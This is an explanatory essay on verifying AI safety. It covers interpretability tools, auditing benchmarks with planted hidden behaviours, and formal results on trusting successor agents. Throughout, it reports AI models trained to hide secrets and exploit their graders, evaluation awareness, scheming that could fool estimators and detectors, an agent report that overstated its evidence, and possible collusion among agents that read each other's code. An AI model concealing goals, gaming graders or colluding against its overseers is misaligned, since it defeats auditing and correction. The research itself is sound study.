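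Suppose the three conditions are independent except in one unusual situation, which has a probability of one in a billion and makes all three true. The real chance of catastrophe is then about one in a billion, a billion times the estimate. The estimates of the separate conditions would hardly change, and three million random runs would have only about a 0.3% chance of including the unusual situation. A scheming model could similarly have parts that look unrelated until they work together. Winer wants to break a network into simple pieces that cannot coordinate like this, but concedes that looking at neurons one at a time would not be enough, because scheming would arise from how they interact.

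Training a model against the estimator makes such errors more likely to matter. Training a model to lower its estimated risk favours models that are safer, but also models whose risk the estimator underestimates. This is Leike's worry about optimising against an automated auditor. A good record on models that weren't trained against the estimator would be weak evidence that it works on models that were.

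A theorem could deal with both problems. If someone proved that an estimator is accurate for every network a given training process can produce, people could rely on it without reading any explanations. They would need to understand the theorem's statement and check that its assumptions held, but Lean could check the proof. The regress would end there, as it would for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

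No such theorem exists. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers random networks, and only on average, so it allows large errors on a few of them. The broader principle is not yet precise enough to prove, because the Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The Center says its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Even if they do, people outside the Center could not rely on this agreement as they could on a proof.

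The Alignment Research Center's estimator may have to rely on some of an explanation's claims without checking them, whereas Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof. For instance, if a training process tried millions of random networks and kept one that behaved in a very unlikely way, the explanation could include this fact but not a short proof of it. According to the Center's *Competing with sampling*, making explanations verifiable would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the size of the network, which would be far too slow for a network with billions of parameters.

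It proposes guaranteeing the whole procedure instead. A second algorithm would track the training throughout and write the explanation as it went, and a theorem would cover this algorithm and the estimator together. The trusted base would include both algorithms and the record of the training, but people could still understand all of them in principle. The guarantee would no longer apply if a capable AI wrote the explanation by some method of its own.

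The Center also relies on watching the training to answer an objection from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing you couldn't learn by running it. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished network could find a hidden behaviour. Winer argues that an algorithm could still record each piece of structure as training added it. This would not help with a model that someone else had trained in secret.

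Without a theorem or tests that reach far enough, people would have to rely on heuristic arguments, which are plausible but unproved. Winer's example from number theory is estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. A mechanistic estimator can assume that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd count, independently of the others, and correct the estimate only for the numbers it has checked. When Winer wrote this in June 2026, mathematicians had not proved that the numbers behave as if they were independent, though Winer noted that the Riemann hypothesis would imply it. The proof in November therefore supported an assumption that people already found reasonable. But they had spent more than a century looking for exceptions, and nobody would have that kind of experience with the structure of a new AI model.

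Winer doesn't claim that heuristic arguments are always right. The Center thinks that when one fails, there is a reason, and a better explanation would include it. Even if that is true, no one can tell from an estimator's number alone whether its explanation is complete.

The estimator also needs a description of the inputs a model will receive, including facts that only data can show, such as how often users ask for help with homework. Winer accepts sampling for this purpose because, although training may have shaped the model to fool people, nothing has shaped users' homework questions to do so. This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but less so for attackers who choose their inputs carefully.

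Finally, an accurate estimate would only measure how often a model sets off the catastrophe detector. If the model can fool the detector, people face the same problem as before, when the camera could show a diamond that wasn't there. The Center plans to address this with anomaly detection, which would flag cases where the detector does not go off for an unusual reason. Winer reports being unable to say how this would work and doubts that anyone else at the Center can. The work is mostly on hold while the Center tries to explain why trained models do well.

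## AI-written explanations of what happens inside a neural network

AI systems already write plain-language explanations of neural networks, because the networks have too many parts for people to examine. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Each neuron is a small unit that computes a number, called an activation, for every word the model reads. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each neuron, eight hours a day, would need more than 17 years to study them all, and current models are far larger.

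### How GPT-4 explained GPT-2

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this job to GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* sets out the three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short explanation, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
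2. GPT-4 then works from the explanation alone and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of some passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity, so a perfect match scores 1.

OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that GPT-4's explanations scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, but the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger networks.

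Even a very high score is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of 300 neurons on new sentences, chosen from the roughly 1,700 neurons that, by their count, scored at least 0.8. The neurons responded to only 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the cases in which the neurons responded. One neuron that supposedly detected days of the week responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday. Within this group, explanations with higher scores were no better than those with lower scores.

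OpenAI had scored each explanation on only ten passages, five chosen because the neuron was very active there and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is half wrong, but the five random passages will rarely mention 2001, so it can still get a perfect score.

### Persuading, predicting and intervening

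An explanation can persuade a reader, predict what the network will do, or correctly imply what will happen when someone changes the network. For example, the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" could easily persuade a reader who sees it next to several passages with "2000" highlighted, but it fails to predict what the network does with sentences about 2001.

Huang and colleagues describe how to test a neuron like this by intervention. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers then rerun the prompt with the neuron set to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the network uses this neuron to keep track of the year, it should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the explanation has failed this test too.

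Huang and colleagues ran interventions of this kind on whole groups of neurons, using tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. On most tasks, changing the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as changing random neurons. Changing neurons chosen by measuring activity directly had a much larger effect, so the explanations had missed neurons that mattered.

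Intervention matters because a network can contain information that it never uses. A neuron might respond reliably to years while the network computes its answer using other neurons. An explanation of that neuron would predict its activity well but mislead anyone who wanted to know why the network gave its answer.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers have since moved from single neurons to a model's whole internal state, which at each word is a list of thousands of numbers, also called an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about these lists in plain English. They run the model under study on some text, copy its activations, and insert them into the oracle's processing beside a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle learns from about a million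 examples with known answers, such as which words came just before. It is usually a copy of the model it reads, with a small amount of extra training.

Researchers then tested the oracles on models they had not been trained on, copies trained to conceal information. Some copies gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. It identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Other copies had been trained on facts about invented people. The oracles recovered about 14% of these facts in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5, using only the activations for a person's name.

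These are impressive results for secrets that do not appear in the text, but most of the oracles' answers about the secret word were wrong, so an auditor would have to deal with many false reports. Nobody trained the oracles to express uncertainty, and they often answer when they have little evidence.

An oracle can also be right without having learned anything about the other model. Suppose someone asks it which currency a model is representing after reading the word "Japan". The oracle can recover "Japan" from the activation and supply "yen" from its own knowledge, even if the model never represented a currency. It would then do well on the test for the wrong reason, like a reporter that imitates people instead of translating. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier version of the method on questions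 like this. With access to a Llama model's activations, the reader was right 64% of the time on average, and the same model was also right 64% of the time when it saw only the original text.

Performance dropped sharply when the reader came from a different family. A Ministral model trained on Llama's activations averaged only about 8%. This result comes from one pair of small models, and Karvonen and colleagues cite other work in which models did read each other's activations. A checker from another company is less likely to share a model's blind spots, but if this result holds generally, it may also be much worse at reading the model's activations. More training does not always help either, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained further on the activations of interest can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

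### Explanations that another model can turn back into numbers

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for a model's private reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short pieces of English, and the reconstructor reconstructs an approximation of the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

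This training does not require the verbalizer's text to be true, or even to be readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers prevented the garbling by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude.

Experiments that edited the explanations gave them some support. Given the line of poetry "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun that line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted the original and edited explanations into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The poem then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

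The details of the explanations are much less reliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations had no support in the text the model was reading, or contradicted it. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, an explanation gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Yet the explanations still carried a lot of information about the text, mostly through inaccurate claims. A judge who saw only the explanations could pick out the true continuation of a text from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time.

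Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew about this problem and recommend reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several words. They hoped more training would reduce the false claims, but on the Claude models the rate stayed about the same. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims became more common as the reconstruction score improved.

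The score depends little on individual claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in one NLA's explanations with false alternatives and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some effects. In small artificial settings where every fact was known, the two halves of the NLA also developed private codes, in which the verbalizer used false words that the other half had learned to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the Claude NLAs, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

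Dingeto proposes training the model under study to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple statistical probe can read. People could then compare an explanation with the probe's output. This caught most false claims in a small language model, but it only works for facts that someone has chosen in advance, so it would not help with a plan that nobody had thought to look for.

### Do the explanations help anyone predict behaviour?

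The best evidence that NLAs reveal something new comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. Qwen was more accurate when it read an NLA's explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so Qwen had picked up information that it could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text, so an NLA would have less to add for a stronger model.

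An auditor usually wants to know what the model would do in different circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), AI agents had to predict how a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some could use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that saw only the transcript, and one based on Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse when it had an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

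These results are compatible, because an activation may contain a lot about what a model has read and very little about what it would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this is one reason their NLAs did not get better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. On some of their other tests, longer training made the explanations less useful while the reconstruction score kept rising.

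### Looking for behaviours that someone has planted

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. All had further training to keep them from confessing.

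The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
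| Chat, plus steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not examine the model's internals. Tools that did raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. The average success rate across all tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind a future model with a real hidden aim would resemble.

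Looking inside the model helped a great deal in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation. On the easiest version of that model, the investigating agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. In other cases, the tool found the evidence but the agent misread it. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

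False leads also waste the investigator's time. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often claimed to have faults they didn't, and the investigator looked into them. The benchmark probably understates this problem, because a run could count as successful even with nine false accusations. Every model tested also had a hidden fault, so the results do not show how often the investigator would accuse a model without one.

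Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that such systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators with an NLA found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% of the time for investigators without one.

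That is a real improvement, but an investigator who fails at least 85% of the time cannot show that a model is safe. The result also depended on which stage of the network's processing the NLA read. Explanations from an NLA that read a later stage mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. The researchers chose the earlier stage because a previous study of the same model had found the relevant information there.

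### Agents that carry out the research themselves

Other agents run their own experiments rather than only describing activations. *FIND* (2023) introduced agents that choose which inputs to try on an unknown function and then describe how it behaves. Newer agents study circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task in a network. An agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) seemed competitive with human experts at explaining the circuits for six tasks. But the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, and the agent may have remembered or guessed the published findings, which won't exist for a new model.

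These agents also write reports, which can be more convincing than the experiments behind them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that reruns an agent's work instead of only reading about it. In one report, an agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its account of a circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%.

### Understanding, or the feeling of it

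Anthropic introduced NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue more carefully that readable explanations are useful because, at the start of an audit, people have only vague ideas about why a model did something and may not know what to ask an oracle. An NLA's explanation can include something nobody asked about. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

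Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld think such explanations identify which state a model is in but not what that state does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they imagine an explanation with two parts. One lists the words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the explanation, may need only the first part. If so, someone could replace the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording happened to alter the rebuilt activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly conjectures that reconstruction rewards an explanation for distinguishing one activation from another, not for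 describing either accurately.

They compare this with a 2005 experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and were then asked to explain their choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking. Many people did not notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those of people who were shown the face they had chosen. The experimenters could tell the difference only because they had a separate record of the choice.

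The same kind of record settles the Russian case. The researchers used the NLA's explanation as a lead to the faulty training data. That data existed whether or not the explanation was accurate, and anyone could look at it, so the researchers did gain some understanding.

Evaluation awareness is harder to verify. NLA explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they made test prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from awareness. The explanations generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. They seem right that this leaves the belief unproven, but the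 evidence is good enough to justify more caution in relying on the test results.

Their objection is strongest for scheming. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and confirm it by other means, but there may be no other way to confirm that a new model has a hidden plan. Šekrst and Geld would accept an account of what a state does only if something observable would fail if the account were false. Planting a behaviour in a model meets that condition, but only for that model.

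People would not have time to read most of the explanations. An NLA produces about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each token the model processes, so a 10,000-token transcript would come with about five million tokens of explanation. In the study of evaluation awareness, another AI system read the explanations and decided which ones referred to a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 of its decisions and agreed with 97%. They were checking whether the system had read the explanations correctly, not whether the explanations were true.

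## Proving that a more capable successor can be trusted

AI-written explanations describe a model that already exists. A more ambitious idea is to prove, before anyone switches on a new system, that it will behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this in 2013. In their setting, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal, and one possible action is to build a successor.

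The agent cannot predict what a cleverer successor will do. Similarly, someone who writes a chess program that plays better than they do cannot predict its moves, because if they could, they could play just as well themselves. They can still expect it to win, because they know how it chooses moves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the agent to establish trust by reasoning about its successor in general, without knowing its particular actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call this requirement the Vingean principle in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

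Delegating to a successor is harder than approving a single action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the first agent has to affirm the correctness of any judgement the successor might make. If the successor also acts only on what it can prove, the obvious way to do this is to prove the statement "whatever my successor proves is true".

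### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the statement φ. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and a theory of numbers can therefore express claims about its own proofs. "□φ" stands for the claim that some number encodes a proof of φ in T, and "⊥" stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The claim that T is consistent, meaning that T does not prove a contradiction, is then ¬□⊥.

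Both theorems apply to any theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic:

- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931).** If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency: T ⊬ ¬□⊥.
- **Löb's theorem (1955).** If T proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then T proves φ: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is ⊥, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

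By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory proves □φ → φ only for statements φ that it proves anyway. This is surprising because □φ → φ looks harmless, so one might expect a sensible theory to prove it for every φ.

A short proof starts from Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ cannot cause a contradiction, and the enlarged theory can prove this. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T produces a contradiction, T must already prove φ.

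### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose Agent 1 reasons in T and wants to build Agent 2, which also reasons in T but finds proofs much faster. Agent 2 will take an action b only if it proves S(b), the statement that b is safe.

1. Agent 1 can prove that if Agent 2 takes action b, then □S(b).
2. To conclude that b is safe, Agent 1 also needs □S(b) → S(b).
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T proves S(b).

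Agent 1 doesn't know which actions Agent 2 will take, so it needs T to prove the implication for every possible action. But if T did, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Agent 1 would instead have to find the provably safe actions one by one, which is the work it wanted to delegate.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It would also arise if Agent 2 were an exact copy of Agent 1, so it has little to do with the successor being smarter. *Paradoxes of rational agency* adds that an agent thinking of rewriting its own code cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

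The obstacle does not affect proofs that somebody checks. If Agent 2 hands over its proof of S(b) before acting, Agent 1 can check each line and conclude S(b) for itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* mentions a similar solution, in which the second agent is not allowed to act and serves only as a theorem-proving assistant. Mathematicians used Claude in roughly this way for the Riemann hypothesis, with a small proof checker in the role of Agent 1. The disadvantage is that nobody can act on a proof until the checker has finished.

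Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because Löb's theorem has a version for limited proof searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to show that certain programs will cooperate. Levine describes a simpler example called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots meet, and let φ be the statement "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, both will find it and cooperate, so T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ, so both cooperate.

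Levine warns that AI agents that can read each other's code could use such reasoning to collude against the people they work for. This gives some mathematical support to Yudkowsky's fear that an AI checker would make a deal with the system it checks, at least if each could read the other's code.

### A descending series of theories

Agent 1 can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ adds the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, meaning that if T₀ proves that a particular number has some property, then the number has that property. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can prove that a successor reasoning in T₂ will be right, and that successor can prove the same about its own successor, which reasons in T₁.

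| Agent | Theory | Further generations it can approve | What it can prove that its successor cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | 3 | T₂ is consistent |
| 2 | T₂ | 2 | T₁ is consistent |
| 3 | T₁ | 1 | T₀ is consistent |
| 4 | T₀ | 0 | (no successor) |

The successors also lose the ability to prove some ordinary mathematical theorems. Goodstein's theorem concerns sequences of whole numbers that usually grow enormously before they return to zero. T₀ can prove that the sequence returns to zero for any particular starting number, and it can prove that such a proof always exists, but it can't prove the general theorem. T₁ can, because it assumes that all those separate proofs are correct. A claim that a program is safe on every input might have the same form, in which case Agent 4 could prove it for any given input but not for all inputs.

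Starting from a much higher theory would delay the point at which the agent runs out of levels. An agent that started a billion levels up and rewrote itself once a second would take about 32 years to run out. But it would still be odd for each generation to reason from weaker assumptions than the last when it is meant to be more capable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each agent can justify activating the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a chosen level. So the countdown can be avoided, but doing so takes a special construction.

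*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Its agents have true knowledge and consistent beliefs but don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem does not follow. The theorem still holds for ordinary proofs in arithmetic, so anyone who uses this approach has to replace "T proves it" with another notion of knowledge and explain why people should rely on a successor that has that kind of knowledge.

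### Replacing proof with probability

Some critics doubted that agents should insist on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent can prove things about the world only by assuming probabilities for what it will observe and for whether its memory is reliable. Its proofs are then no more dependable than a statistical estimate based on the same assumptions. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that an agent could be very confident in its successor without a proof.

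That year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be almost exactly right. Under this property, called probabilistic reflection, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

"Almost" is necessary because of sentences like G, "the system gives G a probability below one half". If the system gave G a probability below one half, it would be certain that it did, so it would be certain that G is true and give it a probability of 1, which is a contradiction. If it gave G a probability above one half, it would be certain that G is false and give it a probability of 0, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, and the system can know this value to any precision short of exact.

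Demski and colleagues note that this system is not computationally feasible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as only a partial way around the obstacle and replaces the goal of exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can run on a computer, though very slowly. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Levine compares these probabilities to stock prices that change daily as more theorems become known. The prices must be set so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a system gradually becomes confident that no proof below a given length derives a contradiction from its own theory, even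 as that length grows very quickly. It can therefore gain confidence in its own reasoning from experience, much as mathematicians do.

However, its guarantees apply only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. It also needs a rule for turning beliefs into decisions, and they do not yet have a satisfactory one.

Researchers have made some progress on trust itself, which they define without reference to proof. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify its future self. It only has to know what rule its future self will use,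 as the Vingean principle requires.

The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, lets the agent be slightly wrong about this value. The error carries through to the final result without growing, and if the agent learns from experience, its average error shrinks to zero. But the average could shrink to zero even if the agent made a large mistake at its 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on. People who plan to hand control to a successor irreversibly need a guarantee about that one decision.

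All these results also depend on the agent's own beliefs about what will happen, so an agent with false beliefs could be content with a dangerous successor. Demski and colleagues hope to extend the theory to people deciding whether to trust an AI, where the same problem would arise.

The obstacle may matter less if part of the system never changes. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about this research, suggested keeping a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while letting what it learns become very powerful. No agent would then have to approve a change to its most basic reasoning. Somebody would still have to show that the fixed part keeps the rest safe.

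### Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers

The Löbian obstacle limits one kind of proof. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) makes the much broader claim that nothing can fully verify an AI. He defines a verifier as anything that checks a proof step by step, whether a mathematician, the mathematical community, a computer program, a combination of these, or a hypothetical superintelligence. Every verifier can make mistakes, so each needs another to check it. Yampolskiy notes that this chain typically ends with a single human, whose mental workings nobody can verify. Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error could cause it to certify itself wrongly.

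Yampolskiy concludes that "AI cannot be verified because AI itself can serve as a verifier". This is true if verification requires absolute certainty, but by that standard nobody can verify a long division either, so the argument isn't specific to AI. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking makes an error less likely and should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

Extra checking adds much more assurance when the verifiers are independent, as the Lean checkers largely were and Kohli's AI judges were not. The chain also doesn't have to end with a single human, since thousands of people can read the same short program.

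### Rice's theorem and the tower of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita's argument starts from Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this theorem for a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update to an AI.

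No gate can always be right about which updates to accept. For any gate, a programmer can write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Making the gate partly random does not help, and hiding the gate's code only makes such an update harder to find.

An actual gate can reject the update and lose only one useful but peculiar program. So the theorem allows a gate that never accepts a bad update, as long as it sometimes rejects a good one.

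Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to a tower of AI supervisors, in which each checks the one below and all modify themselves over time. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will remain safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify in advance that a given supervisor will keep working correctly. Adding another supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the new one at the top would also lack a certificate.

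The mistake is to apply a result about all programs to a given supervisor. In computability theory, only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, because any single yes-or-no question is answered correctly either by a program that always prints "yes" or by one that always prints "no". We may not know which program is right, and our axioms may not settle it, but Rice's theorem does not show that we face either problem with any particular supervisor. Likewise, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, yet anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and exits will stop.

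A smaller problem is that the theorem about modification, as stated, assumes that a program that never does anything fails the safety property. The theorem therefore doesn't cover "never causes harm", which such a program satisfies. This is easy to fix, because the proof only needs some programs to keep the property when they are modified and others to lose it.

### Must a supervisor be as general as what it supervises?

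The tower also depends on the claim that only a general AI can adequately supervise a general AI. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that the supervisor has to represent everything the AI might do, so it must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program given enough time and memory. But being Turing-complete doesn't make something a general intelligence, since most programming languages are Turing-complete.

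A supervisor doesn't have to represent everything the AI might do, as Lean's kernel and the weak verifiers in interactive proofs show. Gumbau Mezquita's tower also requires every supervisor to keep modifying itself, but people can leave a proof checker unchanged for years.

Gumbau Mezquita separately argues against weaker supervisors on the grounds that they can observe only finitely many of a system's responses. A system could respond correctly to every input the supervisor checks and wrongly to others. Even if the supervisor added a new test at every stage, the system could each time pass all the tests so far but fail the next one.

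This is correct for supervisors that only watch what a system does, which includes every benchmark and most automated audits. It does not apply to a supervisor that reads the code. For example, a program might take a whole number and double it. Nobody can test it on every possible input, but one line of algebra shows that the output is always even.

Reading the code of a neural network is far less informative, as attempts to explain even tiny networks show. Gumbau Mezquita's argument therefore describes people's situation with today's models well. It doesn't show that the same must be true of future models, because people could design systems that are easier to reason about.

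### Building systems so that proofs are possible

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose starting from components already proved safe. Combining these only in ways that preserve safety can produce infinitely many systems, all of them safe.

Their simplest example is a filter. A judge program inspects each output of an AI model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless output that it is certain to approve. The combined system therefore never produces an output the judge rejects, whatever the model does.

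Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues' approach can certify only one finite system at a time, because no algorithm can decide every safety claim about all possible finite systems. This is again a limit on a universal procedure. The argument for the filter takes a few lines and applies to any model that always finishes its calculation. It would still hold if the model rewrote itself every day, as long as the model could not alter the filter. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may no longer apply if people restrict how a system can modify itself, but notes that the system would then lose capacity for self-improvement.

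The filter has two weaknesses. An agent that keeps working in a loop might never produce an output for the judge to inspect, so Melo and colleagues also want systems that must stop after a certain number of steps. More seriously, the proof only shows that the judge approves of the outputs, so the system can still give a persuasive but harmful answer if it satisfies the judge.

*L3M* (2026) describes a more practical design, for agents that write their own extensions. Lean checks the extensions, and people review only the actions that the system cannot safely reverse. The designers do not try to prove one theorem that covers the whole system.

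### What it costs to insist on proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after it proves that the change will raise its expected performance. Moser and colleagues show that any system that requires such a proof must miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new program is better than the old one may require proving that the old one would run forever without producing an answer, and no computable set of axioms proves all true claims of that sort. A Gödel machine could also run into the Löbian obstacle when the value of a change depends on further changes the new version would make.

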